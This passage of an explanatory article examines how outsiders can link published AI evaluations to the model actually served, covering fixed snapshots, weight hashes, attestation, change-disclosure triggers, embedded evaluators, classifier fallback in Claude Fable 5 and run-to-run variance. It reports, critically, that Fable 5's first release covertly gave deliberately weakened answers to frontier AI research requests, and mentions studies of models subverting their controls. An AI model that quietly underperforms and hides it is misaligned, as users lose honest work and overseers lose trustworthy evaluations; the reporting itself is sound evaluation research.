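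Anthropic comes closest to letting outsiders match a published evaluation to the version they are using. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its model identifiers has referred to one fixed snapshot, and the company says in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. A customer who calls claude-opus-4-7 therefore has good reason to believe that most of the card describes the model they are using.

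Abraham and Bucknall still call this a partial success. Some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Such a maximum is a sensible estimate of how dangerous a model could be, but it does not describe the snapshot on sale. The customer must also trust Anthropic that the weights behind the name are the ones it tested. Anthropic fixes the weights but not the filters and routing around them, so a refusal rate in the card can go out of date while the identifier remains correct.

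Anthropic's zero on the last row of the table depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. In one place, Abraham and Bucknall require only that an outsider can use public information to match an API response to the right evaluation. Anthropic arguably meets that standard for most of the Opus 4.7 card, since the identifier is fixed and the card covers the released snapshot. Elsewhere they require a public mechanism to verify that the served weights, instructions and filters match the tested ones, and no developer has one. It is therefore fair to write that "the Opus 4.7 card describes the snapshot sold as claude-opus-4-7, according to Anthropic", but the attribution is necessary because outsiders cannot check the claim.

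### A second audit and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same result with a different sample. It covers the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts, none of which met its full criterion for a chain of custody. That criterion is broader than Abraham and Bucknall's three-part test because it also requires the provider to state clearly when a change in behaviour leads it to re-evaluate the system or narrow its earlier safety claims.

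The paper also reports four limited tests of deployed systems. The first examined cases where a system redirects the user for safety reasons without refusing. The second compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses programs send requests to. The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated probes for 30 days under deterministic settings, which are meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. The tests showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and time.

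The paper does not attribute these variations to any particular mechanism, because public information does not link the deployed system to a specific evaluated version. Only the 30-day probe directly tests for change over time. Most of the probe results can be explained without an update, since a system can treat the same request differently in two languages on the same day. A published refusal rate measured in one language may therefore not hold in another, even when the version matches exactly.

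*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) extends this doubt to the scaffold, the software around a model. In its tests, the same scaffold raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. A customer who knows which weights they are using and adds a familiar scaffold still can't predict the result from the model's score without it. The paper recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested and state which claims about deployment the evidence supports.

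The problem also affects models that run on users' own devices rather than on a provider's servers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined one such language model. Its vendor made capability and safety claims for a version with a private adapter, an add-on that specializes the model for a task. Other developers can ship only the general base model and, without access to the adapter, cannot test the version that the vendor's claims describe.

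The model name in an API response provides some evidence of the version, mostly when it changes. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek endpoint was returning a new model name in September 2026, which let the researchers separate later results from earlier ones. An unchanged name is much weaker evidence that the version is the same. A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, compares two routes to a Gemini model that reported the same version but behaved differently. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt. This never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have supplied it, and the caller cannot tell which.

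### What technical remedies would prove

Replicate's content hashes are the best existing link between an evaluation and a deployment. An evaluator who records the hash can later request the same file, but must trust Replicate to supply it. Developers who keep their weights secret could also print a hash of the tested weights in the system card, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights. Customers who can't see the file couldn't check the hash, but publishing it would commit the developer to one set of weights, and an inspector with access to the servers could later check whether the deployed weights matched.

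Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The disclosure is the company's own statement, so it proves little, but it can expose a mismatch. If a developer evaluated its model in the 16-bit format BF16 and the host declares the 8-bit format FP8, the host is not serving the configuration the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall take Together AI's practice as evidence that the other hosts could disclose precision too.

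Hardware attestation would replace some of the trust in the provider with trust in a chip maker. A secure processor computes a hash of the software and data it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one in the evaluation report. A match shows that a genuine chip loaded those exact files, as long as nobody has broken the chip's security. The match doesn't cover files left out of the hash, so if the hash includes the weights but the classifier runs on another machine, the provider can replace the classifier and the hashes will still match.

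A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip as well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that lets someone verify a computation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs. To connect the proof to a published evaluation, the evaluator would have to confirm that the tested weights were the ones in the commitment.

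Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the prototype's overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is too much for everyday traffic but might be acceptable for spot checks. The auditor would have to request each proof after receiving the answer, because otherwise the provider could run the promised model only for the requests it knew it would have to prove. A proof about the model alone also wouldn't show which hidden instructions came before the user's words, or whether a filter blocked other requests before they reached the model.

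### When must a provider report a change?

None of these techniques requires a provider to disclose updates. The European Union's AI Act imposes documentation, transparency and monitoring duties on providers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties, including measures on keeping model documentation current and reporting updates. But this documentation goes mainly to regulators and to companies that build on the model, so an outside tester may never see it.

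Abraham and Bucknall also point out that these rules rely on terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for substantial modification, based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. A new system prompt requires no training, so such a threshold would not cover it, however much it changed the model's answers.

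Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers for what a provider must do when a system changes. The provider would have to carry out a full re-evaluation if a change moved benchmark results past a set threshold, significantly altered refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduced a new dangerous capability. It would have to update its documentation if answers to a large set of prompts drifted past a threshold, whatever the cause. It would also have to log, within a fixed period, any change to components such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or computing budget, even if nobody had measured an effect.

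The logging rule would probably help outside testers most because it requires no agreement about thresholds and covers the layers that a snapshot's name leaves out. The tester who saw the refusal rate rise from 81 to 88 percent between March and April could check whether the provider had changed its filters in between. An entry for April 2 would not show that the filters caused the rise, but the tester could ask the provider about that change.

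The other triggers depend on numbers that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. A provider could also tune its system to the reference prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changed. They acknowledge this risk and would reduce it by rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders unpublished ones. Since providers would be reporting on themselves, the proposal also includes legal protection for people who benchmark systems in good faith for research or oversight. Otherwise, a company could disclose changes as required and still use its terms of service to stop anyone from checking them.

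### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's servers might rely on someone who can. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI systems, now had access close to that of Anthropic's own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. With suitable access, such a team could compare the record of a tested snapshot with what the production servers run, which no API customer can do.

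The public might not see much of that evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, not which version customers reach. But if METR checked versions under the same terms, readers might get its judgement without the evidence behind it. That would still be better than the provider's word alone, because METR has its own reputation to protect.

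On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

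The published aims of two of these groups do not include checking that customers receive the snapshot OpenAI evaluated. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment, or the controls on them, during training, evaluation and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

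Embedded evaluation may make it harder to link findings to a served version. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, misses dangers that arise earlier inside the company. That is a good reason to examine many internal versions, but some of the findings will then describe models that no customer can use. Apollo has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so it may be able to state which kind of version each finding concerns.

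### Why providers withhold details

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist disclosure triggers also because fixed thresholds would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce the freedom that silent updates give them.

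Some of that freedom is worth keeping. When someone finds a prompt that gets past a filter, the provider should be able to fix the filter within hours, without first completing a full evaluation or describing the flaw to people who haven't found it. Publishing a classifier's exact rules would also help attackers write requests that it doesn't catch.

But connecting an evaluation to a version takes much less information than that. A log entry recording that a classifier moved from version 14 to version 15 on November 20 would help testers see which older refusal rates need rechecking, while giving an attacker very little. The provider could patch first and log the change afterwards, within the reporting period that Abraham and Bucknall propose. They note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they don't claim that the risks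 are the same. Security is an even weaker reason to leave the snapshot's identifier out of a system card, since customers already include that identifier in their requests.

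## What does a score mean when several models answer under one name?

A tester can send a request with the correct identifier and still get an answer from a different model. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners can use. Fable 5 adds classifiers for dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Many published scores for Fable 5 are therefore scores for a pair of models.

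### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, the visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. They check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A harmless question can therefore trigger a classifier because of an attached document.

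What happens next depends on whether the request came through an app or the API. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers, and a notice tells the user so. Through the API, the caller gets a refusal unless fallback is on. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that they must turn on fallback in each request, because no setting does so for a whole account. The same prompt, sent to the same model name on the same day, could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app and a refusal through the API.

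Claude Code, the coding tool that some evaluators used as their harness, also switched models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have missed the switch.

A classifier can also fire when Fable 5 is partway through an answer. With fallback on, the API keeps the partial text, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. Later turns in the conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on some of its biology benchmarks, most refusals by Fable 5's successor came after the model had started its analysis. The median such run had already executed four commands. A completed task may therefore contain work by both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

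Anthropic has changed the pairing since June. It now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and it updated the biology classifier in August. A score for "Fable 5 with fallback" should therefore be reported with a date, as should a score for an alias.

### The arithmetic of a blended score

Let f be the share of tasks diverted to the fallback model, a the requested model's accuracy on the tasks it kept, and b the fallback model's accuracy on the diverted tasks. If the tester accepts answers from both models, the score is

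(1 − f)a + fb

If the tester counts every diverted task as a failure, the second term disappears and the score is (1 − f)a. The difference between the two scores is fb, the fallback model's contribution.

Vals AI, which runs a large set of AI benchmarks, switched fallback on because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 then scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 percent, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it dropped from second place to 94th.

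If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the whole 37.6-point gap. Opus 4.8 must then have answered at least 37.6 percent of the questions, and at most 44.4 percent, because Fable 5 got the other 55.6 percent right by itself. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89 percent, and Opus 4.8's was at least about 85 percent.

Anthropic measured 94.1 percent on the same benchmark for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without Fable 5's additional safeguards. The blended score happens to be close to that figure because both models in the blend are good at these questions. The 55.56 percent is far too low as an estimate of what the weights can do, but it is about what a customer would get by sending such questions through the API without turning fallback on.

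The effect depends heavily on the subject. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Anthropic has said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That is compatible with a share of around 40 percent on GPQA Diamond, because few ordinary sessions consist of graduate-level science questions. A provider's average for all its traffic is therefore a poor guide to f on a particular test.

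### Why the overall scores cannot stand in for a and b

Using each model's score on the whole benchmark in the formula can give the wrong result. Classifiers select tasks by subject, so the diverted tasks are not a random sample, and the fallback model may also inherit unfinished work.

In Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of trials. The average of the two models' scores, weighted by that rate, is 86.9 percent, but Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. If it matched Mythos 5's score on the trials that didn't fall back, it succeeded on only about 70 percent of those that did. Chance could account for much of a gap this small, but later figures show a gap in the same direction.

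Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports those figures. It gives both scores and the number of diverted tasks, so readers can calculate a and b. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02 percent on Terminal-Bench with fallback and 79.03 percent when Vals AI counted the 23 fallback-assisted tasks, out of 267, as failures. Those scores correspond to 227 and 211 passes, so the fallback-assisted tasks produced 16 passes out of 23 (70 percent), while Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the other 244 (86 percent). With only 23 tasks, the true rate for diverted work could easily be 50 or 85 percent. The reporting is still a good example for other evaluators, because it takes one extra sentence and lets readers apply whichever scoring rule they need.

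The published figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, are inconsistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates of 22.8 percent for the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6 percent for the diverted ones and 22.0 percent overall. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, but putting 0.35 into the formula gives an overall rate of 21.0 percent. The three pass rates imply that f was about 15 percent, or between 13 and 17 percent given the rounding.

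The 35 percent may include tasks where a classifier fired but the evaluators did not score the task as diverted. The evaluators may have weighted some tasks more than others, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The article does not explain the discrepancy, so 35 percent cannot be taken as the share of the exam that Opus 4.8 answered.

The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends less on that share. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0 percent of all tasks, so Fable 5 was one percentage point behind on the tasks it handled alone and two points behind overall.

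### Which score answers which question?

| Treatment of diverted tasks | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model's answer | (1 − f)a + fb | How well does a customer do with fallback on? |
| Count them as failures | (1 − f)a | How often does the requested model itself deliver a correct answer? |
| Leave them out | a | How accurate is the requested model on the tasks its classifiers let through? |
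| Remove the classifiers and rerun | a new measurement | What can the weights do? |

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, followed the first rule. It gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, and recorded fallback on about 8 percent of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, with fallback to Opus 4.8 on 9 percent of questions. Publishing that share keeps the uncertainty fairly small, because Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself must lie between 48 percent (if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right) and 58 percent (if Opus 4.8 got them all wrong). On GDPval-AA, which covers office work, Artificial Analysis reported fallback on only 2 percent of tasks.

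The share also needs a unit. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4 percent of the output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) in its test of Fable 5.1. That figure can't be compared with June's 8 percent of tasks, because a task counts as diverted whether the fallback model wrote one line or all of it.

Leaving out the diverted tasks can inflate a model's score if its classifiers tend to flag hard tasks. Comparing models this way is fair only if every other model is scored on the same remaining tasks, as in the comparison with GPT-5.5. The fourth measurement usually requires the provider's cooperation and covers a system that the public can't use, but it is still the right one for judging how much damage someone who stole the weights could do.

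Fallback can make safety test results worse. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and the classifiers flag 80. Fable 5 answers 2 of the other 20 harmfully, and Opus 4.8 answers 4 of the 80 flagged requests harmfully. The rate of harmful answers is 6 percent with fallback and 2 percent without it, even though the weights and classifiers are the same. A refusal rate measured through the API with fallback off therefore doesn't describe the app.

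The classifiers can also change under the same name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had reported a score of 65.5 percent on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software-engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 54.8 percent for the re-release. Nearly all the loss was in debugging, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent, while the score for building and connecting systems fell by two points. Results on a separate benchmark of professional work barely changed.

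Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags more harmless debugging requests and diverts them to Opus 4.8. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but the company did not publish the share of tasks diverted. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3 percent, about 20 points below Fable 5's June result. If diversion reduced the expected score on each newly diverted task by that average difference, the classifier would have had to divert about half the benchmark to produce the drop. A smaller share would be enough if the diverted tasks were those where Fable 5 had the largest advantage, or if switching models partway through a task made the result worse.

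### Recording the model that answered

An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by saving the fields that record which models handled each request. In Anthropic's API, the response names the model that finally answered, and the usage record lists each model that attempted the request. Bricken and colleagues recommend counting fallbacks from the usage record rather than from the marker placed in the answer where the models switch. That marker is missing from turns that sticky routing sends directly to Opus 4.8.

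Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) evaluation software, does this bookkeeping automatically. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it records both the requested model and the model that served each response, including responses under sticky routing, and counts the fallbacks for each task. A tester can therefore calculate f, a, b and the first three scores in the table from one run with fallback on.

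Even these logs don't show which kind of classifier blocked the first attempt, because the API doesn't report it when a fallback model answers. The tester therefore can't tell a cybersecurity flag from a biology flag. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure, the software issues a warning and ignores the option. A tester who moves an evaluation to one of those hosts and overlooks the warning may compare a blended score with one that treats refusals as failures.

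With fallback off, Inspect by default passes a refused task to the scorer, which typically gives it zero. UK AISI warns that this is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A reader who saw only Fable 5's 55.56 percent on GPQA Diamond would conclude that the model was poor at science.

Inspect can instead treat a refusal as an error and report its category. By default, the first such error stops the evaluation, so a tester who wants complete results must also set Inspect to record errors and continue. The category is worth keeping because the API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocks a request or the model itself declines.

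### Fable 5's hidden limits

The original release of Fable 5 had another restriction that none of these records would have revealed. When a request was aimed at frontier language-model development, such as designing the systems that train large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer under its own name instead of refusing or handing over to Opus 4.8. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first edition of the system card: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

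The card listed three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and applying a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Fine-tuning changes the effective weights, so a user affected by it would not have been using quite the model that Anthropic had evaluated. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

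Anthropic restricted this work because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained why it hid the restriction. It argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and would let it release the model sooner.

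Critics objected to both parts. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow.

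Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the launch, apologized, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. This addressed the objection to hidden degradation, but the restriction Howard objected to remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also defended the restriction on national-security grounds, saying that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to optimize their chips.

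Even a rare hidden limit is worse for evaluation than a common visible one, because a tester can count refusals and report them as missing data, but a weakened answer is recorded as an ordinary mistake. The 0.03 percent estimate is not very reassuring, since a benchmark on AI research would consist largely of the affected kind of request. In September, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 35.03 percent when Vals AI tested it on five tasks in autonomous language-model research. Under the June policy, an outsider could not have told whether a score like that reflected the model's ability or Anthropic's interference. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives with visible limits, but users can at least report those.

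The system card disclosed the policy on one of its 319 pages, so a careful evaluator could have excluded AI research from any conclusions. Another provider might not disclose such a limit. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that hidden changes of this kind undermine public promises about how a company trains its models, because the company can override the trained behaviour for selected requests or users. Forethought proposes "system specs", which would extend those promises to everything that shapes an answer. A spec would give employees and auditors a definite promise to check, though it would not prove that the company had complied.

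### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had introduced similar rerouting four months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic but acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When it published the page, only a test version of its command-line tool told users about the switch, and notices in its other products were still planned.

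Some users discovered the rerouting themselves. On February 12, 2026, a paying customer noticed that the service had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the response. The resulting thread, *Ask HN* (2026), also includes a report of rerouting after the user had verified their identity, OpenAI's remedy for people it had wrongly flagged. Neither post describes the user's work in enough detail to prove that the classifier was wrong, though the second suggests that the remedy had failed.

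OpenAI was then applying these checks mainly to whole accounts and planned to move to checking individual requests. Under account-level checks, a tester who runs hacking tasks could get the account flagged, and GPT-5.2 might then also answer the next test, even if that test has nothing to do with security. The tester could easily mistake the lower score for a decline in GPT-5.3-Codex. Using separate accounts for security tests and other tests would reduce this risk, and the model name in each response would show whether GPT-5.2 had answered.

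## How much do results vary when nothing has been updated?

Two runs of a test rarely give the same score, even when the same model answers every request and the provider changes nothing. Run-to-run variation is the difference in scores between repeated tests of the same served system under the same recorded conditions. A tester needs to know how large this variation is before treating a changed score as a sign of an update.

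Suppose the tester who got 12 harmful answers to 100 prompts on November 3 sends the same prompts again on December 1 and gets 19. The system may have changed, but random word choice or a stricter grader could also explain the increase.

### Random word choice

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every option, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

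The variation in the total between runs depends on how likely each prompt is to draw a harmful answer. If 12 of the 100 prompts always drew one and the other 88 never did, every run would give exactly 12. If each prompt had a 12 percent chance of drawing one, the count would have a standard deviation of 3.2, and about a quarter of runs would fall outside the range from 9 to 15. Both systems average 12 percent, so the tester has to repeat the test to tell them apart.

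Real tests usually fall between these extremes, with a few borderline items causing most of the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on a model that its developers hosted themselves. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 0.94.

### Temperature zero

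The same prompt often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make them identical because the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

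The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Calculating (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

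When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the fix slows the server. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix.

### Agents on coding tasks

Different wording in a model's output often leaves its score unchanged, but an agent acts on what it has just written, so a small difference can lead to larger ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two temperature-zero runs that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One agent then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

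To measure how much scores vary between runs, researchers ran three open-weight models in two harnesses each, at temperature zero and at the temperature each developer suggests. Each of the twelve configurations attempted the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Two of the models ran on the researchers' own deployment, so a provider's silent update can't explain the variation in those models' scores.

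Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the variation, and it changed what the test measured. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points at both settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier.

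Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

A team that tests agents on one task of its own may need even more runs. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

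They used hosted models and point out that their figures include the effects of any changes the hosts made during the study. Run-to-run variation measured on a hosted system is an upper estimate of the variation without updates, because silent updates may have contributed to it. Doing the repeated runs within a few hours reduces the risk of an update between them, but misses variation between busy and quiet times of day.

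### Timeouts and computing resources

An agent's score also depends on the resource limits of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor use, and the most generous had no limit.

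The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the success rate changed no more than it would by chance, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

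Repeating a test does not average out this kind of difference. A tester who moves to a larger machine between November and December may see a higher score in every December run, even though the served system has not changed. Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slow API leaves an agent less time to finish. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect.

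Benchmark maintainers can reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Test environments also change as the outside software they depend on changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the tasks, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed.

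### The grader

Graders can also give the same answer different marks, and how often they do depends on how clear the decision is. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had a language model sort 600 replies into fixed categories twice, and 98.5 percent got the same label both times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

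A judge that gives nearly the same scores each time may still score differently from other judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge the safety of 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the result, while random differences between repeated judgments accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Running the same judge again would have revealed almost none of the uncertainty. A repeatable judge can also be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 541,000 judgments by 21 models, reports that highly consistent judges often strongly favor answers in a particular position.

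Grader drift is a change in the grader's standards between two tests. It can happen when a provider updates a hosted judge. If a new version marked 8 percent of the 88 harmless November answers as harmful, that alone would raise the harmful count from 12 to 19. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called one judge through the alias jev-latest and did not log the version in its main runs. A separate check on the same day did log it, and all 2,250 responses listed the same version, so a change during the main runs is unlikely.

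Human graders can drift too, for example by becoming stricter as they see more cases. To rule out drift, the tester can mix the saved November and December answers and have the same grader mark them all in one session, without seeing the dates. If the November answers get clearly different marks from the ones they first received, the grader's standards have changed.

### Is a rise from 12 to 19 more than chance?

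Suppose that the graders were consistent. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate the tester would find with unlimited prompts of the same kind. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 12 harmful answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 3.2 percentage points. For 19 out of 100 it is about 3.9 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

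SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which here is about 5.1 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, so the rise of 7 points has an interval from about −3 to +17. The results fit a slight fall, no change at all, or a harmful rate that more than doubled.

A larger test would narrow the interval. The tester would need about 415 prompts in each run to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 12 to 19 percent.

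### Comparing the same prompts

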